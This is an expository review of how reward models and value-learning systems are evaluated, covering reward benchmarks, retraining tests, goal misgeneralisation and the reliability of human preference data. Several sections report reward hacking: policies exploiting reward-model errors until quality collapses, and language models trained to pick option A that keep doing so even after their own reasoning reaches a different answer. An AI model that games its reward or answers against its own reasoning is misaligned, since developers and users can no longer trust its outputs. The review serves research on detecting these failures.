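Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same language model, each on data in which they had reversed a different share of the labels. They used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they compared the gain from optimising against the copy with the gain from optimising against the true reward. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that ranking the copies by accuracy also ranked their results perfectly. Copies with nearly the same accuracy sometimes led to quite different results.

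Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the test pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one, and for PPO when they compared a top answer with a middling one. This is probably because PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to tell good answers from very good ones. The correlation for PPO fell when the researchers reworded the benchmark's prompts so that they no longer matched the prompts used to grade the policy. Drawing the test answers from the policy itself did not consistently help.

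These correlations may be higher than they would be for reward models in general, because the ten models differed only in how many random mistakes their training labels contained. Reward models from different developers can also have systematic faults, such as scoring long answers too highly, and two models with similar accuracy may differ greatly in these faults.

Frick and colleagues made the comparison with real users. They took nine reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. For each of 8,000 prompts, the language model wrote 16 answers, and the reward model picked the best one and a worse one. They then trained the language model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no reward model during training. Over six days, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting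 models without knowing which was which.

The original model received a rating of 1,178. Training on five of the nine reward models raised the rating to between 1,189 and 1,216. A model with the highest rating would be expected to beat the original in about 55% of votes. Training on the other four gave ratings between 1,172 and 1,176, so it made no improvement that users could detect. One of these four reward models had 340 billion parameters. Another had 20 billion, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family was one of the five that raised the rating.

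RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings. This may be partly because all nine models scored well on RewardBench, so their scores differed little. Frick and colleagues tried 12 measures across 12 kinds of task. Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor, and the highest correlation they found was about 0.8. A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the outcome better than its average score did, perhaps because a system trained on it can exploit any weak spot.

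Knowing whether the reward model ranked whole language models in the same order as people did was almost no help in predicting how well it would work in training. A reward model can evidently rank systems well and still be a poor guide for training one.

A correlation of 0.77 from nine models is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.95, and the researchers tried many measures before finding the best one. DPO may also have hidden some failures, because each reward model scored a fixed set of answers and the policy could not search for answers that exploited its weaknesses. Still, this is the most direct evidence available, provided the votes are a reliable standard.

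### A harder benchmark

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the first RewardBench's pairs of answers with sets of four. In most categories, only one of the four is correct. About 70% of the prompts are messages from real users that no earlier benchmark had included. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench.

The new format could account for most of the 20-point drop, so the old scores weren't necessarily inflated by that much. A reward model that is right about 90% of pairs would score the correct response above three others only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Malik and colleagues did find a hint that developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for those Malik's team had trained.

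Scores on the new benchmark predicted best-of-n performance well. Across 113 reward models, they had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers each model picked from sets of 16. But most of the tasks had right answers, as in maths, programming and factual questions, so the result may not hold for matters of taste.

The results for PPO were very different. The researchers used it to train the same policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and a comparable model trained with DPO had reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the DPO model's level, so a low score in that range understated how well a reward model worked in training.

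Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse when used to train a policy. They had started from a different language model than the policy had, or had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a good reward model to their own language model, instead of downloading the highest-scoring one. These results also leave out some overoptimisation, because the researchers reported each policy at its best point during training, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still have scored well.

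The abstract of *RewardEval* (ICLR 2026) matches that of *RewardBench 2* almost word for word. It is very likely the same work under a new name, so it does not count as independent confirmation.

*R-Align* (2026) also finds the same weakness in newer benchmarks. It compares two language models that act as reward models by writing out a judgement. They scored similarly on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations. When each was used to train a copy of the same small language model, the reward rose steadily in both cases. But on separate tests of general ability, science, programming and following instructions, one trained copy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

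*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tries to improve accuracy as a measure by giving more weight to the mistakes that would do the most harm during training. The new measure usually tracked the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a reward model can follow individual preferences, reports that its scores track the results of best-of-n and PPO much more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. That would be useful for a personal email assistant if other groups can reproduce it.

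### Accurate reward models that train slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them, because it makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the policy writes three drafts and the reward model ranks them correctly, with rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The reward model's accuracy is perfect, but training on these rewards barely changes the policy. A second reward model gives the same drafts 0.5, 0.8 and −0.6. It ranks the first two in the wrong order, but the policy quickly learns to avoid the third.

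Razin and colleagues express this through reward variance, which is the variance of the rewards over the answers that the policy currently tends to write. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying all rewards by a constant would raise the variance, but engineers already put reward models on a common scale. A reward model can still have low variance across the drafts the policy writes if most of its range goes to separating readable drafts from gibberish that the policy never writes.

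A second proof shows that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The proof uses an extreme case and a simplified policy that stores a separate number for every possible answer. But in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

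Low variance slows training. A perfectly accurate reward model with low variance would eventually lead the policy to good answers. A less accurate one with high variance may produce most of that improvement quickly, but the policy may then start to exploit its errors. The better choice depends on how long the engineer plans to train.

This helps to explain why accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of PPO, since best-of-n keeps the top-scoring answer however small its margin. The theory also implies that no reward model is best for every policy, because a reward model that gives clearly different scores to a weak policy's answers may give nearly equal scores to a strong policy's. The failures in *RewardBench 2* with mismatched language models are consistent with this, but Malik and colleagues did not establish the cause.

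The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own work, suggests that both problems occur in practice. The team first asked a language model to score answers one at a time, but the scores within each group of answers covered only about a quarter of the available range. Asking it to compare answers in pairs worked better. The reward model also favoured long answers, so the team subtracted a penalty for length. In the first version of the training, quality on a separate in-house test peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. In the second version, quality levelled off early, and in the final one it improved throughout. The team measured quality with its own test, but developers have little reason to report failures that did not happen.

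### Rewards that work for only one policy

In preference learning with robots, the policy and the reward model are usually trained together, and researchers report how well that policy performs. The result can look good even if the reward model is poor, because a policy that already walks well needs only small corrections and rarely encounters the situations the reward model gets wrong.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested the reward models separately:

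1. They trained a reward model and a policy together, using a simulated teacher that followed the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. They froze the reward model, so that it could not learn anything more.
3. They trained a new policy on it, starting from random behaviour.
4. They graded both policies with the ground-truth reward.

One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of feedback, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, then trained five new policies on each model. With more training, the first policy performed better but the new policies performed worse. A researcher who looked only at the first policy would therefore have picked the setting whose reward models were worst for training new policies.

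The choice of clips probably explains this. A policy that practises a lot soon runs well, so nearly all the clips for comparison show good running. The reward model learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but it gets few examples of a robot progressing from floundering to running, which is the stage where a new policy has to begin. This resembles the flaw that Freire and colleagues found, where the teacher never saw the states that the policy had learned to avoid.

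In a second task, an agent earned rewards for staying in the inner of two rooms. The first policies stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave a high value to an arbitrary spot in it. New policies then went to that spot. Some of the new policies did much better than the policy trained alongside the reward model, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned close to nothing.

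When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models instead of using one, every new policy did at least as well as its predecessor. Averaging helps because five models are unlikely to make the same arbitrary mistake in the same place. Averaging made almost no difference to the first policies, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the improvement.

These are small experiments with simple rewards and a programmed teacher. The amount of practice mattered a lot for HalfCheetah but had no clear effect in the small grid tasks. McKinney and colleagues say the remedies may not work at a larger scale. An earlier study reported similar failures with Atari games, so the problem is not limited to these two tasks, though the cause in Atari may be different.

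A reward model that fails to train a new policy does no harm if the engineer wants only the first policy, for the environment in which it learned. McKinney and colleagues argue that in that case the method has learned a policy, not really a reward function. This matters to anyone who claims that a system has learned what people want. It also matters in practice, because if a company replaces the language model behind its email assistant and keeps the old reward model, the new policy may not learn the old policy's behaviour.

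### What retraining tests add and cost

A retraining test checks whether the reward model contains enough information to produce the desired behaviour in a new policy, without the policy trained alongside it. It can expose gaps in the comparisons, arbitrary rewards in unfamiliar situations and a poor match with the new policy, all of which benchmark accuracy can miss. Retraining in the original environment does not test whether the reward would work in a new one.

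The test needs no new comparisons for training, because the reward model is frozen, but it takes much more computing. In the HalfCheetah experiment, training five new policies for each reward model meant six training runs instead of one. The test needs several new policies because a single one might succeed or fail by luck.

Grading the new policies costs nothing extra if a ground-truth reward exists. Otherwise, people have to judge them. Volunteers cast the 12,190 votes in the study by Frick and colleagues. At the rate Dubois and colleagues paid for comparisons, those votes would have cost about $3,700. Frick and colleagues call the whole process extremely expensive and say the expense limited them to nine reward models.

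Engineers can rule out many bad reward models before training a system on them. They can have the policy they intend to train write a few dozen answers to each prompt, then ask people whether the answers the reward model scores highest are better than ones picked at random. The variance of the rewards across these answers also indicates whether training is likely to be slow. However, some reward models in *RewardBench 2* picked good answers from sets of 16 and still gave poor results with PPO, so passing this test doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

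During the full training run, the engineer has to measure quality with a separate judge whose scores are not used to train the policy, because in the *R-Align* experiment the reward rose just as steadily for the policy that collapsed as for the one that improved. With regular checks of this kind, the engineer can also see when to stop. They may be enough for a single assistant whose reward model won't be reused. A team that plans to publish a reward model, or keep it through several generations of language models, has much more reason to pay for retraining.

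## Does what was learned carry over to new situations?

A retraining test shows whether a reward model can be used to train a new policy in the environment where the reward model was learned. An email assistant will also have to deal with senders, topics and quarrels that were not in its training. How it handles them depends on what it learned, and its behaviour in training is often consistent with several possibilities.

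Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of seven cells and earns a point for reaching a coin at the right-hand end. After training, it walks three cells to the right and collects the coin every time. It may have learned to reach the coin or to go right. Both rules produce the same steps and the same perfect score, so no amount of testing with this layout can distinguish them.

If the experimenter moves the coin to the left-hand end, an agent that learned to reach the coin still scores 1, while one that learned to go right scores 0. The experimenter has to choose the new position with some care. If she picks one of the six other cells at random, the agent that always goes right still collects the coin half the time, which could be mistaken for partial understanding.

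A system that learns from a person has the same difficulty. If the person compares clips recorded in the original corridor, all the clips she prefers show the agent going right, so a reward model can fit her answers by rewarding either going right or the outcome she wants.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that this happens in practice. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The layout changed from level to level, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

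In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. This may be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, such as getting stuck or running into an enemy, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

The reward in this experiment was correct throughout. A value-learning system could therefore infer a user's reward function perfectly and still train a policy that pursues something else.

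Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by chance. The trained agent missed the real coin slightly less often than an agent would miss an invisible one, so the coin seems to have influenced it slightly.

In another test, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to find lines rather than yellow things, and the training did not distinguish between those goals.

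### How much variety is enough?

A little variety in training can help a lot. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, they had to scatter the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on where the cheese usually was.

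Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few unusual cases may be too few to teach an agent the right goal. Suppose the coin lies at the left-hand end of the corridor in 1% of training episodes. An agent that always goes right then averages 0.99 points out of a possible 1. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best score, it may stop at the policy of always going right. They proved more generally that if the share of cases that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one is no larger than the shortfall in score that training tolerates, some policy that training could accept pursues the wrong goal. The proof shows only that this can happen, and how likely it is depends on which goal is easier to learn.

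They then varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10% in three small maze games. In two of the games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough. Given these results and the 2% in CoinRun, a developer has no safe figure to rely on.

One proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is largest. An agent that always moves right has no regret when the coin is on the right and a regret of 1 when it is on the left, so this method keeps presenting levels with the coin on the left until the agent changes. In theory, the method prevents goal misgeneralisation across every level it can generate. In one game where ordinary training failed, it worked when only 1% of levels separated the intended goal from the unintended one. However, one version did worse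 than ordinary training in the most complicated game, apparently because it could not estimate the best possible score.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the unusual levels too. That is a large assumption for value learning, because the reward has to come from a person, and an unusual situation is by definition one about which she has given few or no answers. The method might still be useful for deciding which situations to ask her about.

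### A language model that always picks A

The CoinRun agents were small networks that learned a game from scratch. A language model starts with general knowledge, which might help it guess the intended goal. Some models did guess it in Çağatan and Zhao's text gridworlds.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a counterpart to the corridor. The researchers turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained language models on them by reinforcement learning, with the right answer always in position A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn it by solving the problem or by choosing A. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled.

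The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose option A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy under the same training. Size alone does not explain the difference, since this Llama model is slightly bigger than one of those Qwen models.

Some models could still do the maths even when they gave the wrong answer. In one example, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters worked out that the answer was 2, which was option D, and then answered A. Such cases made up 66% of this model's answers according to a language-model judge, but 19% according to a stricter check that looked for the right number at the end of the reasoning. The true rate is uncertain, but both figures are far higher than for the same model after training on shuffled answers, when they were 6% and 0% respectively.

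The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. A smaller Qwen model chose A on 72% to 80% of fifty general-knowledge questions, compared with 24% to 32% after training on shuffled answers. When asked to help choose a career, it picked killing people for money 84% of the time when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The model was evidently choosing by position rather than content, so a tester who listed killing only as option A would have wrongly concluded that the model favoured it.

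Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models further on shuffled questions. Some recovered, but two of the three runs of the smaller Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. A developer who checked only the maths scores could wrongly conclude that she had repaired the model.

This test was deliberately extreme. Real training data rarely has such a perfect pattern, the models are small by current standards, and the career question is a single prompt. But weaker patterns are common. If a user nearly always prefers the shorter drafts because they are more direct, an email assistant may learn to be brief rather than direct.

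Emergent misalignment, a problem in language models related to goal misgeneralisation, occurs when training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly in general. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists cases in which the narrow subject was harmful advice, or even unpopular tastes in art. In such cases the training data are often objectionable, whereas Mishra and colleagues rewarded only correct answers.

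### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which works from observed behaviour, runs into the corridor problem directly. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. At least four reward functions fit this record:

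- one that ignores dogs and rewards stopping for people
- one that rewards stopping for people who have dogs with them
- one that rewards stopping for people or dogs
- one that rewards stopping for any object, including a plastic bag.

The driver means the third. If the car learns the second, it may run over a dog that is out alone, and dogs are so rarely out alone that the record may contain no such case.

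More data of the same kind may not help. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a precise account of what stays unknown when all the behaviour comes from one environment. The reward in situations that the person never reaches could be anything. In the situations she does reach, behaviour cannot distinguish a reward function R from

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \psi(s) - E[\psi(s')]$$

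Here s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, and ψ is any function that assigns a number to each situation. This change, called potential shaping, never affects which behaviour is best, because the added terms cancel along a route.

In the corridor, for example, a person might move the agent with a left button and a right button. One reward function gives her a point for reaching the coin. If ψ is the distance to the coin, the second function gives the same point, plus 1 for each press of the right button and minus 1 for each press of the left (or 0 for pressing left against the wall). Every route to the coin earns exactly 3 more points than under the first function, and reaching the coin is still the best she can do.

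Suppose someone swaps the wires so that each button moves the agent the other way. This changes the environment's dynamics, the rules for what each action leads to. With the first reward function, the agent learns to press the left button and reaches the coin. With the second, it presses the right button, moves to the left-hand wall and stays there, earning a point for every press. The extra terms cancelled only because they matched the original wiring.

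Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that when rewards are random, comparisons based on their averages cannot reveal how they vary around the average, but most uses need only the average.

Watching the person in a different environment can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. If she goes to the coin both with the original wiring and with the wires swapped, the second reward function no longer fits. One demonstration with the wires swapped would be more useful than ten thousand more in the original corridor. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations in as few as two environments can be enough if their dynamics differ sufficiently. The paper proposes a way to choose the environments, because demonstrations are hard to collect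 and an experimenter usually has only a fixed set of environments to choose from.

### Tests that change the situation on purpose

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to systems that imitate demonstrations. Each system learns a task for a simulated robot, such as moving coloured blocks into a group, from demonstrations in one arrangement. The experimenter then changes one thing at a time, such as the colours, shapes, layout or how the robot moves. Existing methods did much worse after the changes. Standard remedies helped when only the appearance changed, but were not enough when the new arrangement called for different behaviour. Testing the systems only in the original arrangement would have overstated how well they had learned the task.

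The people a system works with can also change. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies. When paired with a program that mimicked human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained to work with such a program. The same gap appeared with real people, but it was smaller. Testing agents with their copies therefore overestimated how well they would work with people, and testing them with the program exaggerated the advantage of training with a human model. Tests with user simulators can exaggerate benefits in the same way.

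Reward models may have a similar weakness, since some of those in *RewardBench 2* gave poor results when used to train a policy on prompts that differed from the ones they were trained on.

### Learning from drivers at full scale

Most of these tests are small, but Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used inverse reinforcement learning to infer people's route preferences on a road network with about 200 million states. They trained the model on 110 million trips made using the app's navigation and tested it on 10 million others. The trips came from a two-week period, with different dates for training and testing.

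The researchers counted a suggested route as correct only if it exactly matched the route the traveller took. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the learned rewards raised the share of exact matches from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, the researchers report a gain of 24.1%, but the detailed results cover only nine test cities.

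The improvement looks smaller when measured by the average overlap between suggested and actual driving routes, which rose from 69% to 72%. Exact matching counts a route that differs by one side street as a complete failure.

In the nine cities, slightly more than half of the gain came from facts about particular roads, which cannot carry over to a road the system has never seen. The baseline matched 42.7% of car trips. A neural network that used general properties of roads, such as distance, speed limit and surface, matched 46.3%, and adding a separate adjustment for every road segment raised this to 50.3%. Some of the road-specific facts were not preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, and the system learned from drivers that the gate was always open.

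The general part of the model also had limits. The researchers trained a separate model for each region, and accuracy dropped when they used one region's model in another. They took this as a sign that preferences differ between regions.

Route-finding is an unusually favourable case for value learning. The map lists nearly all the possible actions, the result of each turn is predictable, and the destination is known. People produce millions of demonstrations without extra effort. The test trips also came from the same fortnight and the same roads as the training trips, so there was little distribution shift. An email assistant has none of these advantages, except that the user's sent emails may provide plenty of demonstrations.

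Even here, the test compared routes and did not measure whether travellers were happier. Some of them were probably following the app's suggestions, in which case their routes partly reflect what Google already recommended. The study is good evidence that inverse reinforcement learning can work with real people in familiar conditions, but weaker evidence that the system would find good routes after a change, such as a new toll or a flood.

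### Can a short test verify values everywhere?

Learning a person's reward function may take a lot of data, but checking whether a system already shares it could be easier. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare such a check to a driving test, with a few well-chosen questions that work for any robot. They call a policy π aligned with a person's reward function R, to within a tolerance ε, if in every situation s

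$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s) \le \varepsilon$$

The first term is the most reward anyone could collect starting from s, by the person's standards, and the second is what the robot's policy would collect.

One example is a gridworld island where the tester gives 50 points for the green goal, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each blue water cell. Her preferences can be written as a list of inequalities that the robot's values must satisfy. Most of these follow from the others, so two questions are enough to test them all. The first is whether the robot would rather finish at the goal than visit more white cells, and the second is whether it would rather cross white cells than water. If it answers both correctly, it is aligned with her everywhere on this island.

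More surprisingly, Brown and colleagues proved that two queries are enough to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments. These environments share the same situations and reward function but may differ in their actions, dynamics and starting points. This seems to solve the corridor problem, because a robot that passed would also behave well after someone swapped the wires.

In each query, the tester designs any environment she likes and sees the robot's entire policy for it, meaning its action in every possible situation. For a household robot or an assistant that manages an inbox, a single query could reveal billions of actions.

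The theorem also requires a rational robot, one that always takes the best action according to a single reward function. This allows two environments to reveal its behaviour in all the others. The CoinRun agent does not fit this description. One of its networks chose actions, and the other estimated future reward and gave the highest value to the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The two networks had learned different wrong goals, so no single reward function describes the agent well. A language model that works out D but answers A does not fit the description either.

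The tester has to know her own reward function exactly. The people in the email study by Lai and colleagues did not know which features drove their choices, so they could not have written down the right answers to such a test.

Mahmud and colleagues object that this kind of verification cannot check the novel situations a system meets after release. Their objection holds for tests designed for one environment, such as the island. It is partly wrong about the theorem, which covers new dynamics. But the theorem assumes that every environment contains the same set of situations, so the tester must already have thought of situations like the dog without an owner.

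Brown and colleagues acknowledge these limits and also tried weaker assumptions. They show that exact verification is impossible if the tester can only observe a robot's actions, because the robot may act differently the next time. In a driving simulation, they built tests from preferences alone. With a simulated person, the best tests classified robots correctly 100% of the time, one of them with only six questions. With preferences from real people, a pilot study produced a test that was right 72% of the time. The pilot was too preliminary to establish the size of the gap, but using a simulated person clearly made the task look easier.

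Drawing a conclusion from a failed test takes fewer assumptions than drawing one from a pass. If a robot chooses water over white cells, the tester has found a real disagreement, even if the robot is irrational or would act differently elsewhere. A few deliberately odd cases, such as a curt message from a close friend or a long one from the manager, could reveal that the email assistant has learned a wrong rule, even when thousands of ordinary emails would not.

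## Do preferences given in a study reflect what people value outside it?

A few odd emails can expose a wrong rule only if the user's own answers to them are a sound standard. Using real people instead of simulated users does not guarantee that. In a typical study, a paid participant reads two drafts of an email to an invented manager, thinks for a few seconds and picks one. She never has to send the email or work with the manager. Someone replying to her own manager has more to lose and knows much more about him.

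It is hard to tell from within a study whether participants' choices reflect what they value outside it. Participants might pick warm, chatty email drafts because they are pleasant to read, even though they would never send them. An assistant trained on these choices and tested on more choices by the same people would score well, but the score would overstate how useful it would be for their own email. A study can also understate how well an assistant would learn from a user who cares about the outcome, because a participant who does not care about an invented manager may choose almost at random.

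### The dispute in experimental economics

Economists have argued about a similar problem for about two decades. They study social preferences, such as generosity and fairness, with simple games played for money. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum such as £10 and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Many players give something, which economists usually interpret as altruism.

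Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, questioned whether behaviour in these experiments carries over to ordinary life. They argued that people's choices depend not only on money but also on how closely others are watching, the context, and how the experimenter selected the participants and tasks. A player who knows that a researcher will see her decision may give more than she would in private. She also cannot walk away from the game, as she might from a charity collector on the street.

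The amount of money at stake also affects the preferences people express. Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics* explains that in Levitt and List's model, financial concerns weigh more heavily against moral ones as the sums grow. Games for small sums may therefore overstate altruism. Similarly, someone rating replies to a customer may prefer the one that offers a full refund because the refund costs her nothing.

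The economist Colin Camerer defended laboratory experiments on three grounds in a reply to Levitt and List, which *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024) discusses. First, they are usually meant to find general principles of behaviour, so a mismatch with one setting does not make them failures. Second, most of the features that Levitt and List criticised are optional, since an experimenter can raise the stakes or recruit different people. Third, he argued that laboratory and field results generally agreed when researchers had matched the two settings closely.

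Al-Ubaydli and List wrote in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that strong conclusions would require more experiments in natural settings that connect to laboratory experiments.

The designer of an email assistant can take little reassurance from Camerer's first argument, because they need to know what particular people want in a particular setting. His other two arguments are more relevant because they imply that a study matched more closely to real use would solve much of the problem.

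### From the laboratory to the street

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested whether people who are generous in games are also generous outside them. Their 363 participants came to a laboratory in London on three days of the same week. On the first day, participants reported how often they had done things like giving money to charity. On the second, they played seven games for real money, including the dictator game and others that involve trust or contributing to a shared fund.

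On the third day, the participants did an unrelated task, received £30 in notes and coins, and left one at a time. Outside, each met a research assistant who asked for one of five things: help carrying two boxes, the loan of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory. Of those asked, 88% helped with the boxes, 70% lent their phone, and between 33% and 58% gave money, depending on the cause.

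Decisions in the games barely predicted behaviour outside them. Of 48 correlations between the two, only one was statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three on average. The games predicted people's reports of their past behaviour slightly better, but no correlation was above 0.2.

The experiment could easily have missed weak relationships. Only 44 to 73 people faced each situation, and with 50 people a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. A single act is also a noisy measure of character, since even a generous person may refuse to lend her phone if she is late. But a strong relationship between the games and donations seems unlikely, because there was no significant correlation even when the three requests for money were combined into a group of 180 people.

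Other studies have had mixed results. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that a 2019 review by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found an average correlation of 0.14 between laboratory and field behaviour, which means that one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to improve the dictator game by making it more like a real request for a donation. Their 440 participants came from a university's pool of volunteers. Most played one or two of four versions of the game, in which they could give away up to about €5, and the others served as a control group. A few days later, participants returned for an unrelated session, received €15 in cash and walked out through a square, where a woman with a collection bucket asked them to give to charity. The table shows how well each version predicted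 what they gave her.

| Version of the game | Average gift | Correlation with donation in the square |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with another participant as recipient | €1.38 | 0.21 |
| A charity receives the money | €2.24 | about 0.18 |
| The same, but players first earn the money by typing | €1.34 | about 0.58 |
| The same, but players give the money to a collector in person | €1.21 | 0.65 |

Naming a charity made people more generous but did not make the game more predictive. Participants who gave nothing in the square had given an average of €1.96 in the charity version. Prediction improved substantially when players had to give away money they had earned. The final increase, from 0.58 to 0.65, was small enough to be due to chance.

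This result supports Camerer's claim that experimenters can fix much of what is wrong with a laboratory task. But the final version of the task closely reproduced the scene in the square, and the added features did not improve predictions of whether participants would look at volunteering opportunities emailed to them a few weeks later. A study that is realistic for one use of an assistant may therefore be a poor guide to another, so a study of how people will judge an assistant's emails should reproduce the features that matter for email.

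In most preference studies, the person judging spends nothing and loses nothing by choosing badly. The same was true in the versions of the game played with free money, which predicted least. No one has shown that having nothing at stake matters as much for judging text as for giving to charity, but it would be sensible to test that first.

### Asking the same person again

Even a participant who takes the task seriously may answer the same question differently a week later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants decided which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity. Each participant answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six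 pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the order of patients and features varied to make the repetition harder to notice.

The researchers defined a participant's stability on a pair of patients as the percentage of times she chose the one she favoured overall. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and the lowest possible score is 50%. Average stability was at least 99% on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% on three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the analysis gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

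Most studies ask each question once, so it also matters how often a person would answer differently if asked again. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time, independently each time, will give two different answers about 24% of the time when asked twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers changed. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one of the controversial pairs, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 when they gave their usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and used these weights to score the patients. Participants were less stable when the two patients' scores were close. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this, so this kind of instability is fairly reassuring. Given enough answers, a reward model can learn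 from close calls that two options are about equally good.

But the changes went beyond individual close calls. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and used it to predict choices for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs. For an invented participant who always followed fixed rules, the figure was still only 89%, so more than half of the disagreement probably came from having only 60 answers per session. The rest suggests that people weighed the features somewhat differently from day to day.

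Unstable answers can make an assistant's test score too high or too low. If researchers collect the training and test answers in one session, the assistant can score well by learning the person's mood that day. If they test it against a single later answer, even an assistant that always predicts her usual choice will be marked wrong 14% of the time if she makes that choice 86% of the time. This difficulty arose when He and colleagues tried to predict individual annotators' judgements.

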